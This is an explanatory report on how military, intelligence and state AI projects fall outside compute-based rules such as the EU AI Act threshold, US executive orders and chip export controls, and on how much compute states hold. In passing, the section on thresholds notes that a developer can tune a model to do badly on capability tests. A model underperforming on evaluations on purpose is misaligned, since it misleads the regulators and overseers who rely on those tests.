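# Government and military AI outside civilian compute rules

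## What do compute rules watch, and who are the state developers?

Compute rules are laws, export controls and reporting duties that apply when someone uses or acquires a given amount of computing power for artificial intelligence. The United States wrote the first important ones in 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China. Later rules used computing power to identify the AI models that regulators should watch. Most of these rules address companies. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, national laboratories and the firms that work for them also train and adapt AI models, and much of that work falls outside the rules.

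### Compute, chips and weights

"Compute" is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and about 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 in 2025. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision typical of training, so it would need more than three centuries to perform 10^25. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would take under twelve days, though real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their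 peak. Developers therefore train on clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together to work as one machine.

A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on far fewer chips than training required. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task, and this usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the file for anyone to download. Compute rules mostly cover the original training, which later users don't have to repeat.

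Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four practical reasons for regulators to watch compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Governments can restrict access to chips because they are physical, whereas data and code copy easily. Computing operations can be counted. A handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of the chips. The burden on industry is also light, since, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year.

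Developers can count their training compute more easily than anyone else can, though. All three jurisdictions covered in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Outsiders can only estimate, and their estimates are imprecise. When Epoch AI inferred training compute from models' test scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it listed 22 models that might be above or below 10^25 operations.

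### Three kinds of compute rule

A training threshold imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risks, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. The count includes the main training run and any fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on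 returning to office in 2025, and California put the 10^26 figure into state law later that year.

Cluster reporting covers hardware, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it. Executive Order 14110 also required owners to disclose the existence, location and computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal connections in a single data centre. That threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, so the government would have known of the site before anyone trained a notable model there. The duty depended on the order, and the Commerce Department had only proposed a reporting rule when the order was revoked.

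Chip export controls are the oldest and strongest compute rules. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, defining those chips by their processing power and the speed of the connections between them. The stated aim was to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed case-by-case approval of some powerful chips for China, provided that shipments there do not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. In November 2026 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, tightened the controls again. The bureau already required licences for chips going to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The new rule extends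 the requirement to chips that those companies use remotely, through data centres abroad. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a heightened risk of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

The threshold for controlling remote access is low. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of these chips. Running at full speed, they would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The bureau's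 reason for the control is that such access could support activities including the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and cyber-espionage.

### The state developers

A state developer is a government body, or a contractor acting for one, that trains or adapts AI models for the state's own purposes. Armed forces are the most visible. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how Ukraine's military deploys small models on modest chips at scale. Intelligence agencies also develop AI. The US Central Intelligence Agency built Osiris, a generative AI tool that summarises open-source material for analysts. National laboratories had large computers long before language models existed. Sastry and colleagues include the US Energy Department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, along with Chinese and Russian efforts, among long-standing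 state supercomputing efforts.

Publicly funded national model projects are more civilian. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model, in 2025. Contractors bring commercial technology into government. In 2024, the American firm Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3 into a military version named Defense Llama.

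There are also state-linked firms, which a government owns, finances, directs or can compel. One such firm, the Saudi state oil company Aramco, made Metabrain, which is on Epoch AI's list of 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Metabrain's estimate is roughly 1.1 × 10^25. The list, which runs to mid-2025, includes no model from a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, but this is weak evidence that none exists because Epoch AI searched only publicly disclosed models.

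### Four ways to fall outside

A state developer can escape compute rules in four ways.

1. **The law excludes it.** Legislators often take military, defence or national-security activity out of a law's scope. The EU AI Act does this for AI systems that serve exclusively such purposes. How much computing power the project uses then makes no difference.

2. **The rule addresses someone else.** Executive Order 14110 placed its duty to notify the government of large training runs on companies. The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that put a model on the market, and an army that trains a model for its own use sells nothing. Export controls bind those who send chips abroad, so a purchase by the exporting country's own armed forces does not engage them. American chip controls therefore press on Chinese state developers and leave American ones alone.

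3. **The work stays below the threshold.** Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sets out four techniques that can produce a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and spending extra compute when the model runs. In Ansari's illustration of the last technique, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons at greater length. A state developer need not be trying to evade anything. An air force that wants software to sort drone footage has no reason to spend 10^25 FLOP on it.

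4. **No binding rule is in force, or the state would be supervising itself.** Since the revocation of Executive Order 14110 the United States has had no federal training threshold. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Even where a binding rule exists, the office that enforces it may belong to the same government as the developer and may lack clearance to see the work. A domestic fine on a defence ministry would move money from one public account to another.

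A single project can fall outside compute rules for several of these reasons at once. Even if the EU removed its military exclusion, an army that fine-tuned an open-weight model on a few hundred chips would still be far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and would have put nothing on the market.

### What a threshold can tell a regulator

A training threshold is a filter that picks out models for closer review, and that review has to establish whether a model is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends this use, and EU law works roughly this way. Training with 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities are equivalent. Thresholds like this are common in law, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats them as a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what they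 can measure. Capability tests measure what lawmakers worry about more directly, but they happen after the training money is spent, they follow no agreed method, and a developer can tune a model to do badly on them.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. By one estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train could be matched three years later with about 6 × 10^23, well under the EU threshold. Training budgets are also growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, as Epoch AI has warned. Work after the main training run makes training compute less reliable still, since current techniques can add as much capability as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

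Gupta and Reddie argue that compute is a poor stand-in for weapons potential wherever the threshold is set, which is the criticism that matters most for armed forces. Their "LLM mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it. They cite the Ukrainian models as a counterexample. These have millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models, and run on boards with roughly a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. They also point to Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Both examples bear directly on the use of weapons, though they fall far below any frontier threshold.

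These cases are hard to rebut as evidence about targeting, and defenders of compute rules had already largely conceded the point. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that specialised military AI would probably need other kinds of governance. The cases are weaker evidence about the dangers the thresholds were written for, such as a general-purpose model that helps a novice make a pathogen or runs a cyberattack by itself. For those dangers, more training compute has tended to bring more capability, though small specialised models are also a worry in biology and chemistry, which is why Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Gupta and Reddie's other example, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with US export controls, shows that the controls left room for a strong model, but not that compute had stopped mattering.

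Their political argument has held up better. They write that Washington never defined the "weaponisation" it meant to prevent, so nobody had to show that a change to the controls made weapons more or less likely, and the limits shifted with trade policy. They cite the Commerce Department's decision in May 2025 to abandon its planned worldwide chip quotas, and the approval of H200 sales to China that December. The November 2026 rule tightened the limits again, with military and intelligence uses as the stated reason, but it is still triggered by a quantity of processing power.

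## Which laws leave military and national-security AI out, and how far does each exclusion reach?

A rule triggered by processing power applies to a defence ministry only if the ministry's work falls within the rule's scope, and lawmakers have defined scope differently. It depends on a system's purpose under the EU AI Act, on who was training the model under the American reporting duty of 2023, and on where a chip goes and who owns the buyer under export controls. The same model can therefore be covered by one law and not another, and its coverage can change when its owner finds a new use for it.

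### The EU AI Act excludes purposes, not armies

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains the exclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's online copy of the provision, prints it with the relevant recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. The first sentence of Article 2(3) limits the Act to areas that EU law covers and preserves member states' powers over national security. The next sentence excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Another sentence excludes systems outside the Union whose output is used inside it only for those purposes, as when an allied army's computers abroad analyse satellite images for a European headquarters.

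The word "exclusively" narrows the AI Act's exclusion for military and national-security systems. If an army lends its image-analysis software to flood rescuers, even for a week, that use falls within the Act under recital 24, and whoever uses the software for the rescue must make sure it complies. A company that offers one system for both national security and policing must also comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. An intelligence agency that buys such a system may still use it outside the Act, as may an army that adapts a civilian product.

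The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it covers military systems "regardless of the type of entity" behind them. The Act does not apply to a private contractor while it runs a surveillance tool for an intelligence agency. It does apply to police forces, even when officers regard their work as a matter of security, and to Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

News reports tend to simplify the exclusion. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, described the Act as excluding defence entirely. That is roughly right for military use of a system, but too broad for the companies that supply the military. The July 2026 amendment did not change the exclusion. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 2(3).

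### The exclusion names systems, and the 10^25 threshold applies to models

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a model lacks the user interface or hardware that would make it usable as a system. The 10^25 FLOP threshold and its duties belong to the rules on general-purpose models, while the military exclusion mentions only systems.

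The omission of AI models from the military exclusion may be deliberate, since two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for testing before release, expressly name "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could conclude that the legislators meant to keep model providers under the Act even when one of their customers is an army. The opposite reading relies on the first sentence of Article 2(3), which protects the member states' national-security powers against the whole Act, whoever does the work for them. That sentence would plausibly protect a model that a contractor trains only for an intelligence agency. It would protect a firm that sells the same model to everyone much less, since writing documentation for the Commission hardly interferes with any state's security. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle which reading is correct.

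The duties also depend on someone placing the model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret that phrase broadly. A provider can be a company, public authority or agency. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Copying a model onto a customer's own machines counts, which is how a contractor would deliver one to an army with a closed network. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act.

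Many military models would fall outside these duties even without an exclusion, because they are not general-purpose models. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is whether it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or simulates weather does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. Neither does software that detects vehicles in drone footage, whoever owns it.

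### What counts as national security?

The exclusion rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which says that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected governments' broad readings of the term. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about laws requiring telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications, it tied national security to "the primary interest in protecting the essential functions of the State". That includes preventing terrorism, but the Court has ruled that it does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, it held that a government cannot set EU law aside merely because a measure serves national security.

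In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reads the *La Quadrature du Net* ruling to mean that only purely governmental activity escapes EU law, which still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes private operators as well as public ones, so on this view it conflicts with the case law, which ranks above the Act. Member states had tried in 2021 to put nearly the same wording into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy.

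The argument's weak point is that governments in the 2020 cases were trying to escape laws that already bound the companies concerned, whereas here the EU's own legislators decided how far a new law would go. Legislators may ordinarily choose to regulate less. A challenger would probably have the harder task of showing that the exclusion itself breaches a higher rule, such as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

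Vogiatzoglou's practical objection is stronger. The Court distinguishes national security from public security by how serious the threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable rather than general and permanent. A judge can apply that test to a particular event afterwards, but a developer can't apply it in advance to a product that will be used against both kinds of threat. Intelligence services also increasingly work alongside police forces. The term "military purposes" is no clearer, and the final Act doesn't define it. When the Act was still a draft, the civil-society group ECNL (2022) asked whether the term covered peacekeeping, post-conflict stabilisation or helping another country against terrorists on its territory.

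Other laws can still apply where the AI Act excludes national-security AI. According to Vogiatzoglou, if an intelligence agency's system uses personal data first collected by an internet provider or a police force, EU data-protection law covers the processing, because the *La Quadrature du Net* limits apply regardless of any dispute about the AI Act. That law protects the people whose data is used, but it doesn't require anyone to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities or report how much compute went into it.

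### American federal rules addressed companies

The United States has set AI rules mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and can bind companies only under powers that Congress has granted. To bind companies, Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that allows the president to demand information from industry.

The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in tests by people trying to make it misbehave. The training rule applied only to companies, but the rule on very large computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations, so a contractor running a government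 laboratory might have had to report a cluster of that size. A separate memorandum, NSM-25, covered the government's own national-security AI, and President Trump replaced it in June 2026. He had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report.

Its nearest successor, an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute threshold and no obligation. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications, runs classified benchmarks for advanced models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. Qualification depends on performance, and a one-page summary from the House Republican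 Policy Committee (2026) cites intelligence-community guidance that defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments.

Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Limits apply to how the government may use the model, and trade secrets are protected (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Commerce Department already runs a voluntary testing programme, in which Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic take part.

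This arrangement lets a military intelligence agency examine companies' models, but nobody outside the government gets to examine the agency's own. It still weakens one common objection to oversight of military AI. If the NSA can test a company's model against secret benchmarks and keep both sides' secrets, secrecy alone doesn't rule out testing.

### California's law stops short of federal activity

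California's SB 53, the 2025 state law that adopted the 10^26 FLOP figure, applies to "frontier developers" and reserves its heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million. The legislature raised the revenue figure from $100 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A ministry or an army laboratory has a budget but little or no revenue, so the heavier duties fit it badly. More fundamentally, under the US Constitution a state cannot directly regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress consents, so California cannot regulate the Pentagon's own training runs, however "developer" is interpreted.

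A contractor above the threshold has to comply with SB 53 even if the federal government is its biggest customer. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But risks from lawful federal government activity don't count, so a company assessing catastrophic risk can ignore what might go wrong when the armed forces lawfully build its model into a weapon. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover a foreign army or an unlawful American operation.

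### Export controls sort governments into friends and others

Export controls have no military exclusion because their purpose is to keep chips away from certain armed forces. Allied governments instead get favourable treatment, under conditions that have changed several times.

The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained the most restricted. Every other country, including NATO members such as Poland, was in a middle tier with a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a government could double it by making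 certain commitments to Washington. Fifty thousand H100s at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, so the quota would have slowed a middle-tier government trying to build a frontier model but not stopped it.

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025), so the quotas never operated.

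An older provision, License Exception GOV, lets exporters send controlled goods to US government agencies abroad, and many of those goods to the agencies of cooperating governments, without an individual licence. For advanced chips bound for restricted countries, the bureau kept only the part that covers US agencies. Most allies did not need the exception because the chip controls did not apply to sales in their countries.

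The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not enforce the Diffusion Rule's country-by-country requirements, but it confirmed in June 2026 that the older licence requirement for companies from arms-embargoed countries still applies everywhere outside the United States. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement also covers companies from Macau and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A British or Japanese defence ministry can still buy thousands of advanced chips without a licence, and no American export rule requires it to disclose what it trains on them.

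### Other countries and international bodies

China's 2023 generative AI measures have a similar effect, though they do not mention armed forces. They apply to services that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a military research institute that does this needs no exemption.

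The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Vogiatzoglou finds the national-security exemption hard to justify because the Council's European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. States that ratified the older convention remain answerable under it if their security services use AI to violate someone's rights.

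In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and limited it to the non-military domain. The panel assesses research and has no regulatory role, but it is the most obvious candidate to produce a shared scientific account of AI risks, and it won't cover military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exclusions comparable to the EU's in national laws across its sample and, partly for that reason, left defence and national-security instruments out of the study.

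### Three cases

Suppose a European defence ministry trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on its own machines, for its own analysts. The system the analysts use is outside the AI Act because its purpose is defence. The model is probably not covered either, but the text does not spell this out. According to recital 97, which the Commission's guidelines quote, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, and putting a system into service includes using it oneself. Read literally, this would subject the ministry to the duties for models above the compute threshold, which its model exceeds tenfold. It is probably more sensible to read the Act as ignoring the step of putting an excluded system into service, and the protection of national-security powers supports that reading.

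A finance ministry that trained the same model to look for tax fraud could not use that exclusion. Once it knew that the training run would pass 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks at most, the deadline that the Commission's *General FAQ* gives for all providers. A US federal department in the same position faces no compute rule, and Executive Order 14110 would not have required it to report the run even while the order was in force.

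In the EU, a firm that sells one general-purpose model to banks, hospitals and an army has to follow the civilian rules for that model because of its civilian sales. It has to document and evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as a breach lasts. The army's own use stays outside these rules. It is less clear what happens after an accident in military use, because the firm may not hear of one on a classified network, and may not be free to report it if it does.

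A firm could avoid the overlap by building a separate military product. Vogiatzoglou doubted in 2024 that many would, since security agencies often lack the money and capacity to develop such systems without industry, and a second version that skips the Act's fairly basic requirements might not be profitable. That was a reasonable guess about the market, but it has become riskier as European defence budgets have grown, and the law does not guarantee that it will hold.

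The third case is a military surveillance system that its maker later sells to the police. The Act then applies, and the seller has to make the system comply. Some limits apply immediately, including the ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places, which has been in force since February 2025 with a few exceptions, such as searching for missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack. If the system contains a general-purpose model that the maker trained for the army, the sale should also count as placing that model on the market, so the compute threshold would start to apply years after the training run.

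Most of the Act's detailed duties apply later. Police systems in its high-risk category must meet its requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight from 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities to comply. A police force that buys a converted military system in 2026 could therefore use it for some time before those requirements apply.

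Critics think the check comes too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, interviewed in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), argued that by the time a system is sold for civilian use, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data or what assumptions went into the design. Training data may be classified, or the army may have gathered it without consent. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that defence systems already have to pass procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice.

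Meeting a military standard may show that a system works reliably in the field, but such a standard was not written to test whether the system misidentifies one ethnic group more often than another, the kind of error that matters most in police work. Statewatch's *Cop out* makes a related point about European policing, where AI can make discrimination look technically neutral.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and the critics' replies

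In recital 24, the EU's legislators justified the national-security exclusion by citing the member states' sole responsibility for national security under the treaty and the particular nature and operational needs of security work. For defence, they added that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

The sovereignty argument is legally strong. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and partly on its power over data protection. Neither gives the EU obvious authority over a model that an army trains and never sells. Gambula similarly argued that constitutional limits prevent the EU from exercising the kind of central oversight that the Pentagon's AI office has over its own systems. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on adaptive military AI, but the Commission describes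 the fund as only a research and development instrument. No EU body has authority to track the resulting systems once a project ends.

But sovereignty only determines who may write the rules, and each member state can still impose evaluation and incident reporting on its own defence ministry. Ajanovic wants such safeguards, along with oversight and human-rights protections, to apply to military and security systems from the start, not only if those systems are later sold for civilian use.

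International law covers less than the recital implies. The laws of war regulate how armed forces attack. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether new weapons are lawful, but a language model that drafts intelligence summaries may not count as a weapon. The laws of war do not require developers to secure a model's weights against theft or to test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, and compute thresholds exist largely to trigger such checks.

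Secrecy is the most practical of the official reasons. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and an intelligence agency that did so would tell its adversaries what it can intercept. Technical documentation could reveal a weapon's limits to anyone who obtained it. These are good reasons to keep such documents from the public, but weaker reasons to rule out independent review altogether, since governments already grant clearances to auditors, judges and members of parliamentary committees.

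*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that governments often regulate their own military AI through unpublished instruments. An outsider who finds no rule for a ministry's model therefore cannot tell whether the ministry has secret rules or none.

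## How much computing power do states hold, and could they train frontier models on it?

Few laws require governments to disclose what computers they own, but civilian laboratories publicize their biggest machines and chip makers publicize their sales. From these announcements, the public can learn a fair amount about scientific computing but very little about computing at intelligence agencies. Several states already own machines that could train a model using more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and an American weapons laboratory owns one that could exceed California's threshold of 10^26. The largest commercial clusters are much bigger, and the American government machine announced on a comparable scale is not yet running.

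### Turning exaflops into training runs

Supercomputer announcements give speed in exaflops, or 10^18 operations per second. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits. AI training mostly uses 16 and sometimes 8, and a finished model can often run on 4.

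NVIDIA (2025) promised a combined 2,200 exaflops from Solstice and Equinox, two machines for the US Energy Department with 110,000 Blackwell chips between them, or 20 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* concluded that the figure almost certainly refers to 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and it matches the chip's 4-bit peak. Moving to 8 bits halves that peak, as the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's specifications for a smaller Blackwell machine show, and moving to 16 bits halves it again. The peak also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and excluding them halves it a third time, to about 2.5 × 10^15, or two and a half times an H100.

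Chips also spend much of a training run waiting for memory, for the network or for engineers to replace a failed part. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assumed that real runs reach 40% of peak speed. At a slightly more cautious 35%, a 90-day run on all of Solstice's 100,000 chips gives:

100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

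Equinox, with 10,000 chips, would give about 7 × 10^25. If engineers managed to do most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, either machine could give up to twice as much.

### What the United States runs and what it has announced

Most of the new American machines belong to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. Its core is the American Science and Security Platform, which the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. In July 2026 the department named the first 278 projects it would fund, and the White House put total federal commitments above $5 billion. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt,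 2026) reports that the official list of challenges includes faster weapons design, as well as chronic disease and the power grid. Some of the money may come from other science funding, though *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the official in charge, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

Solstice is the largest machine in the programme. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) says that Solstice and another machine, Equinox, will train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". Both are planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but in mid-2026 Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". Neither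 the department nor Nvidia said who would own the chips. The department described "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", and Nvidia said that Solstice would include companies' own use cases.

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shows more clearly how such a partnership works. It has more than 4,000 AMD chips, and AMD paid part of the cost. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the machine, reserves half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission (a node is a server, here with eight chips). Paying public and private customers get the other half, and AMD uses some of that time for its own development and testing. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 3,200 chips for 18 days. At 35% of peak, that is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a single minimum order would stay under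 the EU threshold.

Lux also shows how far these dates can slip. The Department of Energy (2025) planned to deploy it in early 2026, but it arrived more than half a year late. StorageReview reported that funded projects were due to start using it in October, and Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported on 20 November that it was live. Lux was the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, so Equinox had missed its date. Lux has 4,000 chips, and Solstice is to have 25 times as many. A larger Oak Ridge machine, Discovery, should follow in 2028.

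The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories' largest working machine is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has about 44,000 AMD chips. It runs at 1.8 exaflops in 64-bit work, and was the world's fastest computer by that measure until June 2026. At 16 bits it reaches about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, equal to some 44,000 H100s. Two successors will go to Los Alamos in New Mexico: Mission, mainly for classified work, and Vision, for open research. Both use Nvidia's next chip generation, Vera Rubin, and NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. NNSA has not published chip counts for either machine.

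Much less is public about military and intelligence computing. The Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program runs supercomputing centres for the Army, Navy and Air Force, and the machines it has disclosed are many times slower than El Capitan. The intelligence agencies disclose nothing comparable, but electricity supply roughly limits how much computing they could run. xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is reportedly supplied with 65 megawatts. If the agency used the whole site for chips of the same kind, it could run about 43,000, roughly the capacity of El Capitan. Nothing public suggests that it has done so.

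### Other states

Britain's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. It is part of the government's AI Research Resource, and IT Brief UK lists robotics, climate science and drug discovery among its uses.

The EU's largest public supercomputer is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the German authorities share its cost with EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and its member states. A new machine, Lumi-AI, is on order for Finland. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, noted that this was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company, so France now owns a leading European supercomputer builder. The EU's AI gigafactories are still at the planning stage.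 The European Commission proposed them in 2025, with around 100,000 advanced chips each and most of the money coming from private investors.

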